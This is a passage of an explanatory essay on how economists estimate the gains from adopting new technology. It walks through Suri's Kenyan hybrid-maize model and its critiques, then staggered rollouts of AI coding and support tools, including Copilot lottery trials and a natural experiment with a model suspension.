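F(c) is the probability of planting hybrid and f(c) is the height of the bell curve at c. An adopter with an 80 percent chance of planting hybrid gets a correction of 0.35. An adopter with a 20 percent chance gets 1.40, because unobserved factors must have favoured adoption much more strongly in that household.

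The researcher then adds this term to the yield equation for hybrid growers, as if it were one more measured trait:

yield = effect of inputs and land + λ × correction + everything else

The coefficient λ measures how strongly the unmeasured reasons for choosing hybrid seed are associated with higher or lower yields. If it is zero, selection on unmeasured traits has not distorted the yields of hybrid growers. A second equation for the growers of ordinary maize has its own λ. With both equations, the researcher can predict any household's yield under either seed, and the average difference between the two predictions is the average effect of hybrid seed.

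The middle step calculates the correction from the same traits that appear in the yield equation, so only the correction's curved shape distinguishes it from them, and that shape comes from assuming a bell curve. Over much of its range the correction is nearly a straight line, and the regression can then hardly separate it from the traits. A researcher who doesn't want to depend on the bell curve needs a variable that affects the choice to adopt but has no other effect on yield, which is the exclusion restriction again. Suri used the distance to the nearest fertiliser seller, which is open to doubt because sellers may prefer to set up where the farming is good, as American seed companies did with hybrid corn.

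The corrected estimates for Kenya were implausible. For the same households, the average effect of planting hybrid, in logarithms, was 2.39 in 1997 and 1.28 in 2004, while the effect on adopters was 0.92 in both years. About two thirds of households planted hybrid in 1997, so the other third would have had to gain more than 5 for the average to reach 2.39. A gain of 5 in logarithms means a harvest well over a hundred times as large. Suri used these figures only as benchmarks, but they did suggest that the farmers least inclined to plant hybrid had the most to gain, which is the opposite of selection on gains.

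### Four histories

Suri's own model uses the fact that the survey returned to the same households. It splits a farmer's productivity into two parts:

log yield with ordinary seed = aₜ + τᵢ + θᵢ + chance

log yield with hybrid = aₜ + b + τᵢ + (1 + φ)θᵢ + chance

gain of farmer i = b + φθᵢ

Here aₜ covers the conditions of the year, and τᵢ is general productivity, which raises the harvest by the same proportion with either seed. θᵢ is the part of productivity that depends on the seed, which Suri calls comparative advantage. It averages zero, so b is the average gain. φ links the baseline yield to the gain. If φ is zero, every farmer gains b, and if it is negative, farmers who do well with ordinary seed gain less from hybrid.

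A farmer plants hybrid maize when the gain is larger than the cost of the seed and the trip to buy it. So a farmer who would gain a lot may still not plant it if the shop is far away or often out of seed.

In the 1997, 2000 and 2004 surveys, half the households always grew hybrid maize, 20 percent never did, and 30 percent switched at least once. With two surveys, there are four possible adoption histories. The example below uses invented harvests in kilograms per acre, assumes the same weather in both years, and applies the equations to kilograms instead of logarithms. Starred numbers are unobserved.

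| History | Year 1 | Year 2 | With ordinary seed | With hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never grew hybrid | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000* | 500* |
| Always grew hybrid | 900 | 900 | 700* | 900 | 200* |
| Left (hybrid in year 1 only) | 850 | 800 | 800 | 850 | 50 |
| Joined (hybrid in year 2 only) | 840 | 830 | 840 | 830 | −10 |

Leavers and joiners have grown both seeds, so subtracting their ordinary harvest from their hybrid harvest gives their gains. Joiners harvest 40 kilograms more than leavers with ordinary seed and gain 60 kilograms less from hybrid, so φ is −60 / 40, or −1.5. The gains of the other two groups are extrapolated along the line with this slope. Farmers who never grew hybrid harvest 300 kilograms less than leavers with ordinary seed, so their gain should be 50 + 1.5 × 300 = 500 kilograms. Farmers who always grew hybrid harvest 900 kilograms with it. The only ordinary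 harvest consistent with that figure and the line is 700 kilograms, which makes their gain 200.

Fixed effects would use only the switchers and give an estimated gain of about 20 kilograms. If the four groups make up 20, 50, 15 and 15 percent of farmers, the average gain is 206 kilograms. A method that compares farmers with themselves could therefore show almost no gain in Kenya even if hybrid maize helped most farmers a great deal.

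### High gains and distant shops

Suri preferred a version that lets the choice of fertiliser depend on comparative advantage too, since about 80 percent of farmers used either both hybrid and fertiliser or neither. It leaves out two of the 22 districts, where many adults had died between the surveys and HIV was common. The average gain from hybrid was 60 percent, and φ was −1.79, with a standard error of 0.28. Farmers who never grew hybrid would have gained about 150 percent from it. Those who always grew it had smaller but still large gains, and those who switched in and out gained almost nothing.

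Farmers with nothing to gain would understandably stop using hybrid seed when it was short and return to it later. The 150 percent return is harder to understand, and Suri explained it by the cost of access. The government set a single nationwide price for hybrid seed, so sellers earned nothing extra for carrying it to remote places. In 1997, households without hybrid lived on average 9.4 kilometres from the nearest fertiliser seller, against 4.7 for households with it. Asked why they didn't use improved seed, 65 percent of non-growers gave high cost as one of their top two reasons and 14 percent gave unavailability.

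Suri also considered economists' usual explanations for low adoption. Farmers can't have been waiting to learn about hybrids, since 90 percent of households had grown them at some point. Credit seems to have mattered little, because 41 percent of households had tried to borrow in 2004 and 83 percent of those had succeeded, with no clear difference between the four adoption histories. Hybrid and ordinary maize sell at the same price, and growers of each were equally likely to say they preferred the taste.

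Distance alone seems too weak to explain why some farmers never grew hybrid maize. Suri estimates that a household 10 kilometres farther from a fertiliser seller gained only about 5 percentage points more from hybrid, while the gains of farmers who never grew it and those who switched differed by 150 points. Travelling five more kilometres to a shop once a season is little effort for more than doubling a harvest, unless the shop has no seed at planting time. Farmers may also mean to buy but have spent the money by then. Suri cites experiments in western Kenya by Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson, who offered farmers a way to commit to buying fertiliser at harvest, when they have cash. The offer raised use by 17 percent, about as much as halving the price would have done.

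### A long line through two points

The gain of 150 percent also rests on very little data. Suppose the joiners in the invented case had harvested 870 kilograms with hybrid instead of 830. The slope would then be −0.5, the estimated gain for farmers who never grew hybrid would drop from 500 kilograms to 200, and the estimated gain for those who always grew it would drop from 200 to zero. A change of 40 kilograms in one average would thus change the estimates for the 70 percent of farmers who never changed seed.

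The same arithmetic works on Suri's real averages. In the full sample, before any controls, leavers' yields with ordinary seed were 0.65 above those of farmers who never grew hybrid, and leavers gained 0.16 from hybrid. Joiners' yields with ordinary seed were 1.01 above the same group's, and joiners lost 0.12 from hybrid. The slope φ is therefore −0.28 / 0.36, or about −0.79, which matches the published estimate (standard error 0.41). Suri points out that the slope can't be calculated if joiners and leavers have the same baseline, but the two groups differ enough to avoid that problem. However, adding controls moves φ to −1.32 (standard error 1.26), and letting the effects of those controls differ by seed moves it to −17.8 (standard error 137).

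Leaving out the two high-mortality districts makes the estimates much steadier. Suri had good reason to do so, because a death in the family can change both the quality of the farm's labour and the choice of seed. But leaving them out also raises the average gain in the preferred version from 9 percent to 60 percent and moves φ from −0.45 to −1.79. Suri described the larger group of steady hybrid growers as facing very low returns in a 2006 discussion paper, but as having high returns in the 2009 text.

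The basic model also fails a test of whether it fits the data. It uses seven unknowns to explain eight average yields, one for each of four adoption histories in each of two years. That leaves one prediction to check, which is that yields should change by the same proportion between surveys for farmers who always grew hybrid and farmers who never did. In the full sample, the yield gap between these groups narrowed from 1.51 to 1.28. The test statistic should rarely exceed 3.8 if the model is right, but Suri's basic versions give values from 11 to 305. Suri had used the same kind of test to reject fixed effects.

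A slope below −1 also means, oddly, that comparative advantage lowers the hybrid harvest itself, so the farmers who do worst with ordinary seed would do best with hybrid. In the invented case, they would go from the smallest harvest to the largest, at 1,000 kilograms. That could happen if hybrids suit particular kinds of poor land, but it's a lot to assume about farmers whose hybrid harvests appear in neither survey.

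### Poor soil, or a large gain?

*Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption* (Suzuki, 2024) raised a more basic objection to Suri's method, which assumes that general productivity, τᵢ, is on average the same in all four adoption histories. Under that assumption, any difference in baseline harvests between the histories must come from comparative advantage, which lets a researcher infer the gain from adoption from those harvests.

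Farmers who care about profit would violate this assumption. Suppose hybrid raises every farmer's harvest by 30 percent, and the seed and fertiliser cost as much as 150 kilograms of maize. A farmer who harvests 1,000 kilograms gains 300 and buys the seed. One who harvests 300 on poor soil gains 90 and doesn't. The farmers who never grow hybrid will then tend to be those with poor soil, though their percentage gain is the same as everyone else's. With a negative φ, Suri's method would wrongly estimate a large gain from hybrid for these farmers because their soil is poor.

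Suzuki generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which farmers maximised profit and the two kinds of seed had different costs. The method got φ badly wrong. Its estimates were accurate for farmers who switched but severely biased for those who always or never adopted. The bias disappeared when Suzuki made the artificial farmers ignore their general productivity. It returned when farmers knew of a shock before planting, such as unusual rain, and controlling for that shock did not remove it. Suzuki offers no replacement for the method and acknowledges that real farmers may not behave like the artificial ones.

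Suri had avoided the problem by writing the farmer's decision in logarithms, where general productivity cancels out. Suri also argued, citing Heckman and Bo Honoré, that this type of model has no empirical content if general productivity affects adoption. That explains why the method has to assume it doesn't, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Seed and fertiliser cost money, and hybrid growers in the survey spent several times as much on fertiliser as other farmers did, so Suzuki's objection probably applies in Kenya.

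Suri relied on yields because profit, the more natural outcome to estimate, is hard to measure on these farms. About three quarters of the labour came from the family, and when Suri valued it at the local wage, half the households appeared to lose money. Suri reported that estimated profits gave similar results to yields.

Michler, Tjernström and colleagues (2019), in *Money Matters*, applied the same kind of model to improved chickpea in Ethiopia, which farmers had adopted widely although it didn't raise yields. They found high economic returns and no significant role for comparative advantage. The choice between yield and profit mattered a great deal here, because yields alone would not have explained why farmers adopted the crop. Tjernström and Michler have since written a *Comment on Suri (2011)* with Dalia Ghanem and others, which Michler (2026) lists as conditionally accepted by *Econometrica*.

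Other econometricians are trying to estimate gains that vary across households under weaker assumptions. In *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models*, Botosaru and Powell (2026) let each household's response depend in any way on its observed circumstances. Where the data are thin, they rely partly on households whose circumstances barely change. They applied the method to how much more food energy poor families get when they spend more, and found that responses varied widely and were not always positive.

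### What a trial would miss

A trial like the one with rice in Bangladesh can't estimate what the technology would do for farmers who turned down the offer. Suri adds that a trial can show whether gains differ between farmers, but can't show how those gains are distributed without assumptions about how farmers choose, because randomising the seed removes the choice. The model estimates a gain for every farmer, including those who never adopted, and suggests why they didn't.

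Suri's model assumes that general productivity is the same across adoption histories, that a single straight line relates baseline to gain, and that nothing unmeasured affected both seed choice and harvest between surveys. The near-zero gain among switchers depends least on these assumptions, because those farmers grew both seeds. It still assumes that they switched for reasons unrelated to their harvests, such as a seed shortage. There is decent evidence of shortages, including one common fertiliser that was missing from the whole sample in 2000. The estimated 150 percent gain for farmers who never grew hybrid depends on all of the model's assumptions, and I'd treat it as a hypothesis.

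This claim can be tested. Researchers could randomly select households that have never grown hybrid maize, deliver seed and fertiliser to their homes before planting, and measure the harvest. A trial led by Michael Carter in western Kenya came fairly close to this design. According to AgroPages' *Hybrid maize boosts yields for Kenyan farmers* (2017), making hybrids bred for the region's middle altitudes available had a very large effect on productivity. That fits Suri's view that supply was the obstacle. However, the trial's seeds were suited to the area, while most of the hybrid maize in Suri's 2004 survey was a variety released in 1986.

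### When the seed company does the selecting

The analysis so far takes the seed as given and treats selection as the farmer's choice. In *An Analysis of Selectivity in the Productivity Evaluation of Biotechnology*, Shi, Chavas and colleagues found selection bias that farmers' choices can't explain. They studied yields from experimental plots of genetically modified (GM) and conventional corn hybrids in Wisconsin between 1990 and 2010.

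A GM hybrid has a few added genes and tens of thousands of ordinary ones that come from conventional breeding. If companies put the new genes into their best corn, GM hybrids will yield more even if the new genes do nothing for yield. Companies have good reason to do this, because adding a gene to another line of corn costs little and the gene earns them more when the corn sells better. A company that sells both kinds may also want its conventional seed to be mediocre, so that farmers with serious pest problems don't choose it to save money. By 2010, four companies had 86 percent of the American corn seed market, and they owned much of the best breeding stock as well as the patented genes.

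Nobody can observe the quality of a hybrid's conventional genes, so Shi and colleagues adapted Heckman's correction to account for it. They found that some of the yield advantage of GM hybrids came from these genes, and that the size of this bias varied with the added gene. The bias grew as the seed market became more concentrated. It shrank as GM corn spread, since companies have less to gain from a quality gap when few farmers still buy conventional seed. Comparing a GM field with a conventional one on the same farm would not remove the bias, because the better conventional genes are in the same seed as the added ones.

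## Staged introductions: a customer-support assistant and 718 software firms

Employers usually give a new AI tool to different groups at different dates, because they have to pay for licences, train staff and review contracts. These staggered rollouts suit difference-in-differences, because the outcomes of people still waiting for the tool can be used to estimate what would have happened without it to those who already have it. People still waiting are also a better comparison than people who turned the tool down, since many of those waiting will soon be using it.

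In the best-known example, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American seller of business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. An AI assistant based on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies and links to help pages during chats. The researchers counted agents as adopters from the month they got access to the assistant, whether or not they took its advice, so the estimates measure the effect of having it available. The 1,636 adopters followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average.

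### Who got the assistant, and when

Agents got access after a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran the sessions, alongside other full-time work, and the firm had budgeted for a fixed number of users. Managers chose who attended and tended to send teammates to different sessions to keep the chat lines staffed. The share of a typical team with the assistant rose from about 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent by January 2021. The trainers' schedules therefore explain much of the variation in when agents got access, and managers' choices explain some of it.

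Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 customer issues an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a raw gap of 0.8. But the agents who got access already resolved 2.0 an hour before the assistant arrived, so 0.3 of the gap existed without it. The assistant doesn't account for all of the other 0.5 either, because support agents improve with practice. Agents who never had it went from about 1.8 issues an hour when they started the job to about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

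Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's productivity over time, controlling for calendar month and time in the job. Agents resolved 0.30 more issues an hour with the assistant, a gain of 15 percent. Their 2023 working paper had estimated nearly 14 percent. Most of the gain came from shorter chats and from handling several at once, while customer satisfaction barely changed.

Less experienced and less skilled agents gained much more, about 30 percent. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with over a year in the job had no measurable gain. The most skilled fifth didn't resolve more issues either, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The researchers attribute this to the AI company having trained the assistant on top performers' chats, so that weaker agents picked up those agents' habits and the top performers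 had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Chats there also got shorter and ratings rose, but there was some evidence that the tool disrupted the best agents' work.

A result like this could come from chance alone. Agents' output tends to return to normal after a few bad or very good months, so weak agents would seem to gain more from anything introduced then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the raw output of weak, middling and strong agents around the date of access. Output rose in all three groups, whereas a return to normal would have lowered the strong agents' output.

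The claim that agents with two months' experience and the assistant match agents with six months' experience and no assistant is less secure, because it rests partly on agents who had the assistant from their first day. The records contain no work these agents did without it, so the researchers could only compare them with other agents.

### Earlier trends and managers' choices

Researchers usually check parallel trends with an event study, which estimates a "gain" for every month before and after access. The estimates for the months before access should be close to zero, because workers don't have the tool yet. If they rise steadily towards the start date, the adopters were already improving faster than the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who went back ten months, found a large increase in the first month of access, a small further increase in the second, and a steady level afterwards.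 A gradual trend among better agents would be unlikely to produce a jump in the month of the training session.

This doesn't rule out the possibility that managers noticed when an agent was about to do well, or waited for a quiet month to send someone for training. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the date when the first member of an agent's team got access as an instrument for the agent's own date. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 issues an hour to 0.55, whereas one would expect it to fall if managers had been picking agents who were about to improve.

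But the instrument has the same weakness as the rice training in Bangladesh. Once one member of a team has the assistant, colleagues without it may copy the better replies, which would violate the exclusion restriction. The start of a team's rollout raised an agent's chance of having access by only about 31 percentage points, so the formula multiplies any effect of copying by about three. Copying would make the instrumental estimate too high and the main estimate too low. The instrument also doesn't correct for managers' choice of which teams went first.

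The firm ran an experiment that might have settled this. In August 2020 it randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to try the assistant. The researchers had no record of who was in the other half, so they compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with all the agents who hadn't, which was no longer a randomised comparison. The gain was 0.20 issues an hour, about 10 percent, with a wide margin of error.

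Some comparisons in the study are still open to selection bias. Agents who followed the assistant's suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25 percent, and those who followed them least gained 10 percent. Following the advice may have caused the difference, or the advice may have suited the agents who followed it better, which would be selection on gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't exclude the second explanation. But they note that the most reluctant agents followed more suggestions over time, which one wouldn't expect if the advice had been useless to them.

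### When the comparison group is still improving

The 15 percent comes from a two-way fixed-effects regression, the kind of model that Crost and colleagues fitted to Indian cotton farms, with agents in place of farms and months in place of years. For decades economists used this regression for staggered rollouts as a matter of course. It can go badly wrong when the gain from a technology grows with use. In this invented example, both groups would have produced 100 throughout without AI:

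| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (starts in period 2) | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Group B (starts in period 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

A's gain is 10 at first and 20 a period later, perhaps because people learn to use the tool better. B gains 10. To estimate B's gain, a researcher takes B's change between periods 2 and 3 and subtracts the change in a comparison group. With A as the comparison group, this gives:

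(110 − 100) − (120 − 110) = 0

B gained 10, but the calculation gives zero because it subtracts A's continued improvement as if B would have improved that much anyway.

The two-way regression makes this comparison without telling anyone. It also makes the sensible one, A against B between periods 1 and 2, which correctly gives 10. With two equally large groups it averages the two and reports a gain of 5, although no group ever gained less than 10. Written in terms of the true gains, the estimate is:

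1 × 10 (A in period 2) − ½ × 20 (A in period 3) + ½ × 10 (B in period 3) = 5

A's later gain enters the estimate with a minus sign, so the more A improves, the worse the tool looks. If A's gain had grown to 40, the estimate would have been −5, even though the tool helped everyone who used it. The problem disappears if the gain arrives at once and then stays constant, because A's output would not change between periods 2 and 3.

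Newer estimators avoid the error by never using people who already have the technology as a comparison group. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method estimates a separate gain for each starting group in each period, comparing the group only with people who haven't started yet or never will. B is a valid comparison for A in period 2, but everyone has started by period 3, so the method can't produce an estimate for that period. If there is also a Group C that never starts and stays at 100, the estimates are 10 and 20 for A and 10 for B, all correct. The researcher then averages them using explicitly stated weights. Equal weights, for instance, give 13.3.

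Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham's method does something similar inside a regression. It estimates a separate effect for each starting group at each point before and after its start date, then averages these effects, weighting each group by its size. It compares each group with people who never start, or with the last group to start if everyone eventually does. This helps in event studies because in the older regression one group's gains can distort the estimates for another, including the estimates before the start date that researchers use to check for earlier trends.

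Both methods still assume parallel trends and that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the tool. They correct how the effect is calculated, but they don't remove the bias that arises when managers pick the agents with the best prospects.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the older regression and four newer estimators on the same agents:

| Estimator | Gain in issues resolved per hour | Gain relative to 1.97 before access |
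|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.30 | 15% |
| de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 11% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 26% |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 29% |

They describe the results as similar, which is generous, because three of the newer methods give a gain well over 1.5 times the published 15 percent. The lowest estimate may be low because that method, in its original form, measures only the effect immediately after a switch. As in the example, the older regression should understate a growing gain, but the gain in this firm grew only a little after the first month, so that can't fully explain why those three estimates are higher. The methods also give different weights to agents who started at different times. All five methods show a gain, and a range of 10 to 30 percent describes it better than 15 percent does.

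### 718 software firms

One firm's chat agents work alone, so the firm resolves more issues if each agent does, but programmers depend on one another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied the staggered design to 718 firms, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and follow code from the first line to the finished feature.

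The adopter here is a firm. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI coding tools. Everyone at the firm then counts as treated, including engineers who never open the tool, which probably makes the estimates smaller than the effect on actual users. But comparing firms also captures how colleagues affect one another, such as the time one engineer spends checking another's AI-written code.

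Chen and Stratton separate coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types, from agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously.

| Measure of code | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |

All three gains from agents are statistically significant, but the only significant gain from assistants is the rise in commits. Chen and Stratton also counted the tasks and projects that firms marked as complete in Jira, a project-management program. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but the increases could be due to chance. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks might have grown larger, which would hide a real gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer.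 The average predicted time didn't change.

They trace the shortfall to code review, in which other engineers read a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the paper covering 500 companies, it wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The August version, which draws on more firms, is less reassuring about quality.

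The effect on jobs was also close to zero. For agents, Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8 percent in its employment of engineers.

### Is the length of procurement unrelated to growth?

All of this depends on early and late adopters having been on similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that buying an AI tool involves gathering information, getting security and legal approval, and running a small pilot. They argue that differences in how long this takes are "plausibly orthogonal to firms' growth trajectories", meaning unrelated to them.

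The argument covers only one of the two steps that determine when a firm adopts. The firm has to start looking for a tool and then finish buying it. Even if buying took a random number of weeks, the start of the search would still depend on the firm. A software company with more orders than its engineers can handle has a good reason to start looking early, and so does one that is losing customers to a faster competitor.

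The length of the process is unlikely to be random either. A bank's security review probably takes longer than a start-up's, and banks and start-ups grow at different rates, which matters here even though constant differences in size or industry don't. The pilot is the weakest part of the argument because it tests whether the tool works in that firm. Firms where it goes well will tend to buy quickly and those where it goes badly may never buy, which is selection on gains.

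Researchers could test this claim with records of when each firm first contacted a supplier. They could check whether firms that were hiring quickly beforehand got through the process faster. They could also compare firms that began looking in the same month, using only the differences in how long approval took.

If the assumption fails, some of the paper's results would be affected more than others. If adopters' finished output would have grown 4 percentage points faster than other firms' without AI, the true ceiling on the gain from agents would be nearer 8 percent than 12, and the finding that finished output hardly rose would be stronger. If it would have grown 4 points slower, the ceiling would be about 16 percent. The gap between code and finished work is more robust, because most things that make a firm grow, such as a new customer, should raise both. Without AI, the same pattern would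 require something that raised only the amount of code, such as a push to rewrite an old system.

### A fast start in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and its history. Programmers who use Cursor can store instructions for the AI in a file alongside their code. The researchers searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for these files and dated each project's adoption from when its first such file appeared. They found 806 adopting projects with at least ten "stars" (endorsements from other users). Half of these had three contributors or fewer.

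Projects that take up a new AI tool tend to be busy and growing. He and colleagues therefore used six months of history, including users, pull requests and comments, to estimate each project's probability of adopting Cursor. They then matched each adopter with three similar projects in the same programming language that hadn't adopted it. They describe the model's performance as strong, since it could usually tell adopters from other projects. But the easier it is to tell the two groups apart, the more they differed before adoption and the harder it is to find good matches.

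They then used the imputation method of Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess. It has two steps:

1. Fit a model of monthly output using only projects and months without Cursor. This gives each project's usual level and the ups and downs common to all projects.
2. Use the model to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor in the months after adoption, and subtract the prediction from what it actually did.

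For Groups A, B and C, the method predicts 100 for A in period 3 and gives the correct gain of 20, because its first step does not use A's improvement.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted, and commits rose by 55 percent. The increase in commits fell to 14.5 percent in the second month, and the gain in speed disappeared after that. The effect on code quality lasted. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 percent, and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42 percent (the paper's discussion gives 25 percent in places).

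Most of the extra warnings appeared because there was more code. After adjusting for project size, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 percent. They also estimated that a doubling of complexity cuts the amount of new code by 64.5 percent, which suggests that quick early work slows a project down later. By their figures, though, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so something else must have contributed too. Their best guess is that many developers got excited, then frustrated, and stopped using Cursor.

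Part of the early surge may be an artifact of how projects enter the study. A project enters when someone commits a Cursor file, so it is active that month by definition, while a matched project may be inactive. That alone would make adopters' output look higher in the first month and then fall back. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten, the effects shrank but the pattern remained. The surge was therefore probably real but smaller than the headline figures.

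Another of their checks has a similar flaw. In months when developers edited their Cursor files, the gain in speed did not fade, which the researchers take as a sign that developers abandoning the tool explains much of the fading elsewhere. But editing the file is itself a commit, and developers who keep adjusting a tool are likely to be the ones it helps. The check selects active months and satisfied users, so it can't show that the others would have kept their gains if they had kept using the tool.

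The fading of gains may not apply to companies, because volunteers can drop a tool when it annoys them and often have nobody to review their code. Microsoft found in 2026 that gains from newer coding agents persisted among its engineers. Almost half of the 806 projects also showed signs of using another AI tool, and the comparison projects may have used such tools without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore compare Cursor with the ordinary programming practice of 2024 and 2025, which already included a lot of AI use.

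### The tool changes after adoption

Unlike hybrid maize seed, AI tools improve after people adopt them, often without the user doing anything. Cursor's agent was released in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025, in the middle of the months when most of the 806 projects adopted Cursor. A project that adopted it in September 2024 was using a different product six months later. If the project's gain changed over that time, the cause could be the developers' growing experience, their fading enthusiasm or changes to the product, and a plot of gains by months since adoption doesn't separate these causes.

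Staggered starts help a little, because researchers can compare the first month of early adopters with the first month of late ones, who have equally little experience but a newer version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for the support assistant and found similar gains, so updates to that tool seem to have mattered little during the study. In a separate study, He and colleagues also got much the same results for projects that adopted before and after the agent arrived. But late adopters are different people from early ones, so the effects of a better tool and less suitable users could cancel out.

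Upgrades are hard to study because they usually reach every user on the same day, leaving no comparison group. A rare exception came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later a US export-control directive cut off access for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored 69.2 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80 percent for Fable 5.

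*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8. The outcome was the share of pull requests merged into a project within a week. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was an increase of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Because the developers hadn't chosen when to lose the model, this comparison is much cleaner than one between people who switch models and people who don't.

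Developers did not use Fable 5 for every pull request, even when they had access to it. The share of pull requests that named the model was 82 percent before the suspension, under 1 percent during it and 27 percent afterwards, so access raised use by about 54 points on average. Hua treated access as an instrument and divided its 1.4-point effect by 0.54, which gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points per pull request written with Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

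Hua also compared developers' work in the week before and the week after five ordinary upgrades. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Across six upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4 percent more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, but the data are consistent with anything from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more.

The title is stronger than these numbers support. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already got 92.7 percent of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged their own work in 95 percent of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but little about whether the code was better or took less effort. Only about 1 percent of merged pull requests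 written with Anthropic's coding tool name the model in their description, and Hua had to rely largely on those. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do. If that's right, the benefits of a better model would appear when people start giving it harder work, which may take longer than a week.

The study also shows that a ranking of models can easily reflect differences among their users instead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7 percent of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2 percent of those that named Fable 5, a statistically significant lead for the older model. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9 and could easily have been chance.

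## Microsoft's coding tools: access by lottery in 2022, by choice in 2026

In September 2022 Microsoft held a lottery among 1,746 of its developers for access to GitHub Copilot, which its subsidiary GitHub makes. By January 2026 its engineers could start using a newer kind of coding tool more or less when they liked. Researchers estimated that Copilot increased pull requests by 26 percent, based on the lottery and two similar trials, and that the newer tools increased them by 24 percent among engineers who chose to use them. The two estimates measure different things, so their similarity does not mean they confirm each other.

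### An invitation by email

In 2022, Copilot worked like autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed Copilot trials at Microsoft and two other companies. The companies had run the trials to decide how widely to use Copilot, and nobody registered an analysis plan in advance. Two of the six researchers work for Microsoft.

Microsoft randomly chose about half of the 1,746 developers, randomising 616 individually and the rest by team. The chosen developers got an email saying that they could sign up for Copilot and describing how it might make them more productive. The others got no such email. Economists call this an encouragement design, in which researchers randomise an invitation, leave people free to refuse it, and use it as an instrument for adoption. The rice training in Bangladesh was another example.

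Only 8.5 percent of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and within two weeks take-up had reached 42.5 percent. But AI coding tools were becoming well known by then, and developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. Microsoft ended the trial earlier than planned, in April 2023, and gave them access.

Cui and colleagues counted developers as adopters from the first time they used Copilot or, at Microsoft, signed up for it. Someone who tried it once and gave up still counted as an adopter.

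### From 4 percent to 22 percent

Over the first 29 weeks, the invited developers at Microsoft completed 3.9 percent more pull requests than the control group. This intention-to-treat effect has a standard error of 3.8 percent, so chance could easily have produced it.

Estimating the effect on people who adopted because of the invitation means dividing by the extra adoption it caused. About 44 percent of the invited developers had adopted by the end of the 29 weeks, and 3.9 / 0.44 is about 9. Yet the published estimate is 22 percent, because most of the adopters started late. A developer who signed up in week 25 was a user for only 5 of the 29 weeks and could not have added to the gap before then. Averaged over all the weeks, the two published figures imply that adoption was only about 17.6 percentage points higher in the invited group:

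effect on developers moved by the invitation = 3.91 / 0.176 = 22.2 percent

The same division gives a standard error of 22 percent, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about a fifth to a gain of about two thirds. Dividing turns an estimate of the invitation's effect into an estimate of Copilot's effect on those who accept, but it adds no information. If the invitation had raised average adoption by 80 points, the same noise in the developers' output would have given a standard error of only about 5 percent.

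### Giving some weeks more weight

The records run to April 2024, a year after the control group got access. By January 2024, 76 percent of the invited developers and 64 percent of the control group had adopted Copilot. Because the gap in adoption had not closed completely, the later weeks still add a little information, but the estimates become much less precise as the gap narrows. If chance differences in output between the groups are typically 4 percent in any period, a 40-point gap in adoption produces an error of 10 percent in the estimated effect (4 divided by 0.40), while a 5-point gap produces an error of 80 percent.

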